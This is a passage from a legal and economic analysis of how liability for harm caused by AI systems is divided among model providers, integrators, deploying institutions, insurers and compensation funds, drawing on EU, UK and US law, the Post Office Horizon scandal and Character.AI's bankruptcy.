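In the EU, a chatbot is probably not a medical device merely because the company behind it knows that some doctors use it for diagnosis. In 2012, the Court of Justice considered a system that recorded brain activity. Its manufacturer, BioSemi, said it was not for medical use, but a competitor argued that it should still meet the rules for medical devices. The Court held that such a product was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose. However, a chatbot company cannot rely on a disclaimer if its advertising encourages doctors to use the product for diagnosis.

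No company then has a manufacturer's duty to investigate the mistake, report it or warn other doctors. The doctor does not become the manufacturer by using the chatbot for a new purpose, because that part of Article 16 applies only to products that are already devices. The AI Act may not impose these duties either, since its list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis. However, a hospital that gave the chatbot its own medical instructions and offered it to all its doctors might have made a device for its own use.

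American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device even if its maker intends it for doctors. Among other conditions, the software must support a professional's judgement and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA began interpreting this exemption more broadly in January 2026. For example, according to the National Law Review, the FDA would no longer regulate software as a device for recommending a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, if it met the other conditions. The exemption does not cover software for patients, so it would not help the integrator in the triage case.

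A doctor probably cannot review the basis for a chatbot's answer. The chatbot can cite medical studies that the doctor can read, but its explanation may leave out what actually influenced the answer. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with specific instructions. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem but does not specify which kinds of generative AI software count as devices.

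If the chatbot is not a device, the American reporting rules do not apply to the hospital either. The patient may still have a product liability claim in the EU, because the new directive covers software whether or not its maker intended it for medical use. But the patient would first have to discover the mistake, and the doctor may be the only person who knows that the suggestion came from a chatbot.

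## What must an institution do when the AI it uses is someone else's?

Unlike medical device law, which puts most of its duties on the company that makes a product, outsourcing law focuses on the institution that uses it. Banks have long paid other companies to run parts of their computer systems. Financial regulators allow a bank to hand over a task but still hold it responsible for the result. For example, a bank whose payment system fails cannot refer the regulator to the software company.

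The principle gives the bank a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. Like the rule for device makers, it works only if those suppliers share their records and help when something goes wrong. Outsourcing rules therefore also regulate contracts, and the newest ones let regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly.

### Full responsibility under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. It covers their use of digital and data services that another company supplies on an ongoing basis, such as a credit-scoring service or a foundation model that a bank uses through an API.

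Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial company that buys technology services remains "fully responsible" for complying with DORA and with financial services law. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the company must also plan how it would leave the supplier without disrupting its business. A bank would use such a plan if a provider withdrew the model behind its lending decisions.

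Article 30 lists terms that the contracts must contain:

| Required term | Which contracts | How it could help after an AI mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the service, including whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it | All | The bank can find out that its scoring vendor relies on another company's model |
| Help after a technology incident, free or at a price agreed in advance | All | The vendor cannot name its price once the bank is in trouble |
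| Cooperation with the bank's regulators | All | A regulator can question the vendor |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its regulators | Critical or important functions | The bank can examine test records and logs |
| Notice of developments that could seriously affect the service | Critical or important functions | The bank may learn of a change of model |
| A transition period when the contract ends | Critical or important functions | The bank has time to test a replacement |

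In the loan example, the bank has a contract with the vendor but not with the model provider. Under supplementary EU rules from 2025, if a subcontractor supports a critical or important function, the vendor must secure for the bank and its regulators the same access and audit rights over the subcontractor that they have over the vendor. In principle, the bank could therefore trace the misread income back to the model.

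The word "incident" can limit the help a bank gets from its vendor. DORA mainly addresses cyberattacks and outages, and it defines the incidents a bank must manage as events that compromise the security of its systems. A model that classified freelance pay as gifts was running normally, so the vendor could argue that no incident had occurred and that it owed no help. A bank that wants help with wrong answers as well as outages should define "incident" more broadly in the contract.

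### British and American rules

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for outsourced work | The financial company | The financial company, and senior managers personally for the areas they run | The bank |
| Contract terms | Listed in DORA | Set by regulators' rules and guidance | Recommended in guidance |
| Direct power over suppliers | Oversight of suppliers that the EU's financial authorities designate as critical | Oversight of suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical | Regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks |

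Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to achieve certain outcomes, such as treating customers fairly. In theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant, but Reed and colleagues argue that in practice the standard is closer to due diligence, because regulators find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure at a firm with sound controls. A British bank that tested its vendor's software properly might therefore have to correct the refused loan and improve its checks, but escape a fine.

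The Mills Review, which examined the long-term effects of AI on retail finance for the FCA in 2026, found that this allocation becomes harder to maintain as AI systems act more independently. It warned of "a potential gap" between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible. Earlier FCA documents had suggested that a firm could not use its AI's autonomy as a defence. According to Reed and colleagues, the review left that question to future reform of liability rules. Until those rules are reformed, a bank would be unwise to rely on the defence, since it chose to give the AI that autonomy.

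In the United States, the three main federal banking regulators issued joint guidance in 2023 based on the principle that using another company does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. The guidance is not binding, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the regulators examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Suppliers must also warn their bank customers of a computer security incident likely to disrupt services for four hours or more. Like DORA, this rule is better suited to outages than to wrong answers from an AI system.

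### When the supplier is too powerful to audit

A regional bank is unlikely to persuade a leading AI company to change its standard contract. Even if the company let the bank's auditors in, they could check its security procedures and still not learn why its model misread a bank statement. Reed and colleagues object that placing the whole burden on one organisation makes it liable for things it does not know about or control. Firms that use AI, like model providers, may also prefer not to look for risks, because careful monitoring produces evidence against them.

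DORA partly solves the bargaining problem by making the terms compulsory. A bank cannot lawfully sign a contract without them, so a supplier that refused them would lose customers across the EU's financial sector. Amazon and Microsoft now offer banks standard DORA terms for their cloud services. Banks can jointly audit a shared supplier and rely partly on independent certificates. To audit a model provider usefully, a bank would also need permission to run its own test cases on the exact version of the model it used.

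A more complete solution is for a regulator to supervise the supplier on behalf of all its customers. DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical, based on how many financial companies depend on it, how important those companies are and how easily they could switch suppliers. One of the authorities then leads the oversight and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes.

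In November 2025, the authorities designated the first 19 suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing foundation models. Banks often reach such models through a cloud company, so the overseer may still see part of the chain.

The overseer has stronger powers to get information from a supplier than to make it change. If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months. The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. In that case, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service,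 which could also hurt the banks' customers.

Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected it to cover major AI providers by the end of the year. It would bring them only partly under financial regulation, mainly by requiring them to have governance like that of the firms they supply.

Direct supervision addresses well the complaint that thousands of banks cannot each inspect the same supplier, but it does less for the loan applicant. Overseers look for risks to the financial system, such as a failure that would stop many banks at once, and have no duty to find out why one person's income figure was wrong. The bank also remains fully responsible under this supervision.

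### Duties that an institution cannot delegate

English law has a similar principle for schools, hospitals and other institutions that look after people. Normally, someone who hires a competent independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's carelessness. But an institution with a "non-delegable duty" can delegate the work and still be liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside company. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for carelessness by the company's staff, even if the authority had chosen the company carefully. The duty arises when an especially vulnerable or dependent person is in an institution's care and has no control over how the institution does its work. The institution must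 also have delegated an essential part of that care to a contractor who provided it carelessly.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this to AI in its July 2026 statement, in a discussion that Mills & Reeve point out was missing from the consultation draft. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a company, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, it would probably seek a contribution from the developer.

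*Woodland* applies only if the contractor was careless, so a patient injured by a defect that no careful developer would have found may have no claim on this basis. A developer could also argue that selling a tool does not amount to taking over part of the hospital's care. The argument for a delegated duty seems stronger when software assesses patients by itself than when a radiologist uses it as a second opinion.

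Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court can order another company to contribute a fair share of the compensation, up to the full amount, but only if that company is also liable for the same damage. If a foundation model developer is not liable to the patient because the use was unforeseeable, the hospital cannot claim a contribution from it. The hospital must normally claim within two years of the judgment or settlement that fixed what it owed, and its contract with the developer may limit what it can recover.

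Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians record why they used an AI tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. In such a claim, these notes could be evidence that a doctor used the tool properly and the fault lay elsewhere, or that the doctor accepted an answer that made no sense.

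### Recovering a payment under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the controller of personal data is responsible for what its systems do with that data. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used software that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters, then tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, saying that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

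Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation, including for financial loss and distress. If several organisations took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, each is liable for all of it. An organisation that has paid in full can then recover the others' shares.

This could help the loan applicant, whose financial loss is not covered by product liability law. Suppose the misread income forced the applicant to borrow elsewhere and pay €6,000 more. Recording the wrong income probably breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. If a court found the bank 25% responsible and the vendor 75%, the applicant could collect the full €6,000 from the bank, and the bank could recover €4,500 from the vendor.

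Each company can escape liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, but the applicant must still prove the breach and the loss. The vendor might also argue that calculating a score and refusing a loan are separate acts of processing. If a court agreed, the applicant might have to show which company's processing caused the loss.

The model provider's liability under Article 82 of the GDPR depends on where the model runs. If the provider analyses the bank statements on its own servers and only on the vendor's instructions, it is a "processor" and is liable only if it breached the GDPR's specific duties for processors or went against those instructions. If the vendor downloaded the model and runs it itself, the provider never handles the applicant's data and is unlikely to be liable under Article 82.

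### The Post Office and Fujitsu

In the Horizon case, an institution and its supplier were both at fault. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, but the people it harmed faced the familiar problem of seeing a wrong result without having access to the system that produced it.

Fujitsu acquired the contract to supply the Horizon software to the state-owned Post Office when it took over the British computer firm ICL in 1998, according to Computer Weekly. Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office made the self-employed postmasters who ran many of these branches cover the shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence.

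| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | The Post Office introduces Horizon |
| 2009 | Computer Weekly reports the cases of seven postmasters |
| 2012–2015 | Forensic accountants investigate for the Post Office, which then ends their contract |
| December 2019 | The Post Office settles with 555 postmasters for £57.75 million, and the High Court rules that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls |
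| September 2020 | A public inquiry begins |
| July 2025 | The inquiry publishes the first volume of its report |

For the first decade, the Post Office had the duty to investigate, but it mostly investigated the postmasters. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the system was reliable (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*).

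Better audit rights might not have changed this. In January 2026, MPs questioned Paul Patterson, a director of Fujitsu's British company, about a document from August 2006. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair said the document showed that Fujitsu had agreed to fix defects and bear liability for losses caused by system errors. In December 2006, the Post Office took a postmaster named Lee Castleton to trial over an alleged shortfall. Patterson said that Fujitsu had never hidden the bugs or its remote access to the system, but that he did not know whether postmasters had received this information for their defence. A contract can allocate responsibility sensibly between an institution and its supplier without helping an injured person who never sees it.

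The postmasters themselves had to establish the facts in court, through a lawsuit, 20 years after the first branches received Horizon. Legal and funding costs took most of the £57.75 million settlement, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant, and the government later set up a further scheme for them. The far larger public inquiry held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*.

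Taxpayers have funded most of the compensation. By the end of July 2026, the Post Office and the government had paid about £1.666 billion to more than 13,300 claimants, an average of about £125,000 each, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Legal fees for running the schemes had added another £126.1 million by the end of June (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). In October, Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) put the total above £1.7 billion, with 87% of claims settled.

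Fujitsu has accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute. But in January 2026, Patterson told MPs that the company had set aside no money in its accounts, would make no interim payment and had received no figure from ministers. It was helping to fund a restorative justice programme that included a helpline for postmasters. In March, a minister told the House of Lords that the size of any contribution was a decision for Fujitsu, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026).

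By July, the government expected a "substantial contribution", to be decided in light of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's next report, according to a minister's letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (2026). The inquiry had still not published that report in mid-November. A Computer Weekly headline of 11 November, listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* page, suggested that news of the contribution would come "very soon".

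The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has called for negotiations to start from an equal split of the £1,666 million, or £833 million each, Computer Weekly reported. Fujitsu's British company made a profit of £15 million in its latest financial year, so it would need support from its Japanese parent, which made more than £1 billion.

An institution that cannot manage without a supplier is badly placed to demand money from it, which makes the government's bargaining position with Fujitsu awkward. Since May 2024, the government has extended existing Fujitsu contracts worth about £500 million in total, some of them for critical national infrastructure. Patterson said that Fujitsu did not want to extend its Post Office contract but had done so at the government's request.

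The postmasters rightly did not have to wait for this argument to end. When the institution pays first, injured people are compensated before it and its supplier settle their shares. But the Post Office could pay because the state backed it financially. A private clinic or small lender that owed more than a billion pounds would have gone bankrupt long before its supplier decided what to contribute.

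### The hospital in the triage case

DORA does not apply to the hospital, because it is not a financial company. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals to manage the security risks from their suppliers, but contains nothing as detailed as DORA's list of contract terms. The hospital could copy the most useful terms, which cover help after an incident, access to records and notice of changes. It should define "incident" to include dangerous advice, and have the integrator keep the logs and the exact version of the model long enough for an injured patient to make a claim.

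The integrator can promise only what it controls, so if the model provider will not keep old versions available, the hospital's right to have one tested is of little use. A single hospital cannot do much about this, but a health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals might be able to. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025 would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including healthcare. As in finance, this would deal mainly with attacks and outages.

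If the hospital is an NHS trust in England, it also has a duty of candour. After an incident that seriously harms a patient in its care, it must tell the patient, apologise, give a truthful account of what it knows and explain what further enquiries it will make. Buying the chatbot from another company does not remove that duty. The hospital may at first have to tell the patient that it does not know why the chatbot gave the wrong advice and has asked the integrator to find out.

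Whether the trust must also pay depends first on whether the patient was in its care. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital had no non-delegable duty for an outside laboratory that had carelessly prepared a tissue sample. The woman concerned was not a patient in the hospital's care. The trust could argue that someone typing symptoms into a website at home is in a similar position.

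The patient could cite *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) in reply. A man with a head injury left an emergency department after a receptionist wrongly told him he would wait up to five hours. The Supreme Court held that the trust owed him a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times, and that the duty began when the department booked him in. A chatbot that registers patients and sets how soon they will be seen is much closer to that reception desk than to a laboratory, unlike a page of general health advice.

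If the patient was in the trust's care and the integrator had fine-tuned the model carelessly, the trust would owe the full €900,000, even if it had chosen and supervised the integrator well. It could then ask a court to make the integrator repay all of it. If the trust had also ignored nurses' warnings and the court set the trust's share at 30%, it would recover €630,000 and bear the other €270,000. It could claim from the model provider only if that company was also liable to the patient.

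The GDPR, which Britain has kept in a similar form, would help the patient only if a breach of data protection law caused the loss. Such a breach is hard to identify if the chatbot misjudged symptoms that the patient had described correctly. If the chatbot had instead relied on another patient's record, which showed no history of heart disease, the patient could claim under Article 82. To avoid liability, the hospital would then have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the mix-up.

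## Who ends up paying after contracts, insurance and insolvency?

A court can find a model provider 20% responsible for an injury, but the provider may not pay 20% of the compensation. Its contract with the integrator may limit what it owes, and an insurer may pay part of its share. A company that has run out of money may pay very little.

In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, companies in an AI supply chain are free to divide the risks, set performance standards and limit their liability. The firm adds that how these negotiations work in practice is a different issue. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes up that issue in its report *Risky Business*. A small integrator may just open an account on the provider's website and accept the standard terms without negotiating.

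### What the standard terms promise and exclude

| Term | What it does | How it might read in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises something about the product, so that the customer can claim damages if the promise proves false | The model will perform broadly as its documentation describes |
| Exclusion | Rules out a type of claim | The model provider does not pay for the integrator's lost profits |
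| Cap | Sets the most that a company can owe | The provider owes no more than the integrator's fees for the past year |
| Indemnity | Makes one company cover another's losses | The integrator covers any claim a patient brings against the provider |

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 used all four. OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation in all important respects, but otherwise supplied it "as is". The terms capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to cover customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims that its model had injured someone. Customers had to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they built. The cap did not apply to these indemnities, so an integrator's indemnity to OpenAI had no upper limit.

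Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 had a similar cap and a similar promise about intellectual property. Covering copyright but not injuries makes some sense, because the provider chose the training data and the integrator chose to use the model with patients. It makes less sense if the provider knew that its model handled chest pain badly.

Google's 2024 terms for its Gemini API banned customers from using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice. An integrator that built a triage chatbot on it anyway would have breached its contract and would have a weak claim for compensation from Google.

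Model providers revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate different ones. Farrer & Co, another law firm, says that when AI is made to order rather than bought off the shelf, the parties are likely to agree on performance levels, exclusions and caps. It warns that an organisation using an off-the-shelf product for critical decisions may be considered "the author of its own misfortune". It advises customers to check whether the supplier has insurance to back its promises.

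### How a cap changes the final bill

Suppose a court finds the integrator in the triage case 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the model provider 20%. The patient collects the full €900,000 from the integrator, which recovers €270,000 from the hospital. The provider's share is €180,000, but the contract caps its liability at the fees the integrator paid over the previous year, which were only €50,000. The integrator therefore ends up paying €580,000, which is €130,000 more than its own share.

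The result depends on which company the patient chooses to sue:

| Situation | Integrator bears | Hospital bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms apply | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
| The patient sues the integrator, and the cap applies | €580,000 | €270,000 | €50,000 |
| The patient sues the provider, which has only the cap | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
| The patient sues the provider, which also has an indemnity from the integrator | €630,000 | €270,000 | €0 |

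The cap limits what the provider owes the integrator, but not what it owes the patient, who never agreed to the cap. EU product liability law also forbids companies to use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

Companies can use contract terms to pass the loss among themselves after one of them has compensated the victim. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. His widow recovered compensation from the hire company, which relied on a contract term to pass the loss to its customer. The Court of Appeal upheld the term because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is meant to protect victims, and the widow was compensated whichever company bore the loss.

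A cap can fail for other reasons. Under English law, a contract can restrict the right to contribution only if it does so expressly. English law also limits the parties' freedom to exclude liability, more strictly in consumer contracts than in business ones, according to the law firm Laytons. A term in a company's standard conditions may have to be reasonable, and a judge can consider the two sides' bargaining power and whether either could have insured against the loss. German courts are stricter about standard terms, even between businesses, and might well reject a €50,000 cap that covered injuries caused by carelessness. A provider can often avoid these rules by choosing another place's law, such as California's, to govern the contract.

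### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Someone with a right to recover money from a company can collect only what the company is able to pay. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbots in the Garcia case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells its business.

Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company's filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, as Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). By August, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI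 Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) adds that the company had tried to save money by training open-weight models further instead of developing its own. This changed it from a model provider into a modifier and integrator. Someone harmed by a later version of its chatbots might therefore have a possible claim against the original model's developer too, but that developer would be only distantly involved, having published its model for anyone to use.

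The company still had $59.4 million in cash, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. At August's rate of loss, the cash would have lasted about seven months. Nobody yet knows how far the company's debts exceed its assets, partly because undecided lawsuits have no fixed value.

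Bot Mutiny found more than 200 parties on Character.ai's list of creditors. The list excludes the company's roughly 163 million past and present users, whom it does not regard as creditors. Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026) reports that the company planned to inform them through its blog and app, saying that even emailing them all would cost too much. It also asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million to the suppliers that store its data and run its platform, including for bills from before the bankruptcy. A bankrupt company has a reason to pay suppliers it needs to keep operating, but injured users have no such leverage.

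Character.ai's banker approached 28 potential buyers and received only one offer, which was unusable. The banker said that lawsuits and regulatory problems had put bidders off (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). At an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November and backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the platform with a bid that Character.ai values at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's report on the auction (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and certain of its legal claims for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

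### What injured families can still recover

The five families that settled in January 2026 will normally keep any money they have received, but any unpaid part of Character Technologies' share becomes another debt in the bankruptcy. The News International reports that the company still faces private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, and those families have several possible sources of money:

| Source | What they could recover |
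|---|---|
| Character Technologies | A share of what remains after secured creditors and the costs of the bankruptcy |
| Its liability insurers | Compensation up to the policy limit, if the policy covers the harm |
| The buyer of the platform | Probably nothing for harm before the sale, if the court approves the usual protections |
| Google and the founders | Their full damages, if a court finds these defendants liable |

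Bankruptcy automatically freezes lawsuits against the company, so a family must file its claim in the bankruptcy case. A bankruptcy judge cannot try a claim for injury or death, so if the parties do not settle, another federal court must decide how much the claim is worth. The family then receives the same percentage of its claim as other ordinary creditors. The freeze generally does not stop regulators from enforcing the law.

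The buyer gets much better protection. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims. An earlier $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs went further. Rijo explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that it required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" from before the sale closed. Such an order lets the new owner run the same chatbots without being liable for the injuries they have already caused. Without it, bidders would pay less, and existing creditors would share a smaller sum.

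Whether a bankruptcy sale bars later claims can depend on whether the claimants received proper notice of it. General Motors sold its business free and clear in its 2009 bankruptcy, and drivers later learned of a dangerous ignition switch that the old company knew or should have known about. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the sale order could not bar the drivers' claims because they had not received proper notice of the sale. That ruling does not bind the court in Delaware, and a blog post gives more notice than the drivers received. But a parent who discovers in 2027 that a chatbot harmed their child could make a similar argument.

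Google is the most valuable defendant for anyone who has not already settled with it, because the freeze on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company. Google hired back the startup's founders in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). That is about 60 times the cash the two winning bids would raise. The families would still have to prove Google's part in the harm.

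Proof could become harder to find. Of the company's 86 employees, 66 left for Disney before the sale, so few people remain who know how the chatbots worked. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, a major concern of the 42 state attorneys general who tried to block the sale (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). But those users' conversations are also the main evidence of what a chatbot told a child, and the company's announcement does not specify who will keep them, though a court can order their preservation.

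In the triage case, the integrator's bankruptcy would also weaken the model provider's €50,000 liability cap, which applies only to claims by its customer, the integrator. Suppose the integrator has €300,000 left for ordinary creditors and owes them €1.5 million, including €900,000 to the patient. Each creditor gets 20% of what it is owed, so the patient receives €180,000. If the hospital and the model provider are jointly and severally liable, the patient can claim the remaining €720,000 from either of them. If a court kept their shares of the blame at 30 to 20, the hospital would ultimately bear €432,000 and the provider €288,000.

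### Why a poor company may take too little care

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this affects behaviour before an accident as well as compensation after it. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss it could not pay.

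Suppose the integrator has €200,000. Its chatbot has a 10% chance of causing a €900,000 injury, and €30,000 of extra testing would cut the chance to 5%. The testing prevents an expected loss of €45,000 (5% of €900,000), which is more than it costs. But the integrator can lose only its €200,000, so the testing saves the company an expected €10,000 (5% of €200,000). If it thinks only about money, it will skip the testing.

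The liability rule changes how much a company must have at stake before testing pays:

- Under strict liability, the integrator pays for an injury whether or not it tested. Testing reduces its risk by five percentage points, which is worth €30,000 only if it has at least €600,000 to lose.
- Under fault-based liability, a careful integrator pays nothing. If a court would treat skipping the test as careless, testing removes the whole 10% risk and is worthwhile once the integrator has €300,000 to lose.

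Fault-based liability can therefore motivate some companies that are too poor for strict liability to influence, but only if a court can recognise that the company failed to run the test. Neither rule motivates the integrator that has only €200,000.

Character.AI shows how quickly a company once valued at $1 billion can become unable to pay, but it doesn't show that the prospect of bankruptcy made the company careless. The company also had investors, a reputation and a business to lose, which the calculation leaves out. A large company might also leave a dangerous product to a small one and profit as its supplier. Holding suppliers liable reduces the incentive to do this, provided they had enough control to make the product safer.

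Insurance could also restore the incentive to test. An insurer that covered the full €900,000 would have to charge about €90,000 to an integrator that had not tested its chatbot and €45,000 to one that had, before adding its own costs. Testing would then cost the integrator €30,000 and reduce its premium by €45,000. If the insurer could not tell whether the integrator had tested, it would charge the same price either way and the incentive would disappear. A company with only €200,000 to protect may decide not to buy the insurance, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

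### Insurers' doubts about AI

Many companies assumed that their ordinary liability insurance covered harm caused by AI, because nothing in the policy excluded it. Some insurers have begun to exclude such harm. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

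The exclusions affect injured people as well as the companies. A British law of 2010 allows a person with a claim against an insolvent company to pursue its liability insurer directly, but the insurer can rely on the policy's exclusions. If an integrator accepted an AI exclusion to save money and later became insolvent, the triage patient could receive nothing from either the integrator or its insurer.

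Insurers worry especially about one fault causing many claims. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) points to AI's potential to cause large losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a €900,000 claim in a year. It expects ten claims a year, costing €9 million in total. If the hospitals' risks are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. But if all the hospitals depend on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still €9 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €900 million in the other, a loss few insurers could survive.

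New insurance policies cover AI explicitly. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from Armilla, a Canadian company that also tests AI systems. The Financial Times reported that it could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy suits an integrator whose supplier changes the model without notice. It is less useful if a chatbot has given dangerous advice since it went on sale, because its performance has not declined.

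### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

EU medical device law requires the integrator to have financial cover in proportion to its risk and size, but most companies that use AI have no such duty. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems and strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission did not adopt the plan. The limit would have covered the triage patient's loss, but everyone injured by the same operation of a system would have had to share it. If one fault had injured three patients who each lost €900,000, each would have received about €667,000.

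Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a software update was to blame. The insurer has the money and expertise to do that, and a reason to do it well. An AI insurer could do the same for hospitals, but only if it could get the companies' logs and test the model.

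A compensation fund can pay people even if nobody was insured or at fault. The best-known American example, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, began in 1988 after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine market. A vaccine tax funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. By 2025, it had paid roughly $5 billion on more than 11,000 claims and dismissed a larger number. People must normally apply to it before suing a manufacturer.

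Applicants to the programme do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other applicants must prove that the vaccine caused their injury. Many cases take years. In 1986 Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and it has not raised the cap since.

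A similar levy on triage chatbots could be small. If they handled 2 million conversations a year and caused one €900,000 loss, 45 cents a conversation would cover it. But vaccines are standard products with a short list of known side effects, and such a list would be much harder to write for a chatbot that can give wrong advice about any illness. A flat levy would also charge careless and careful integrators the same amount. The fund could deal with that by charging more for products with worse records, or by paying the patient and then suing the company at fault. Either way, someone would still have to find out why the chatbot had told the patient to wait.

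## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm?

The prospect of paying compensation can change how a company behaves before anyone is injured. Economists therefore judge a liability rule largely by the precautions it encourages. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. By that standard, a company should spend €30 on a test that prevents €50 of harm on average, but should not run a test that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

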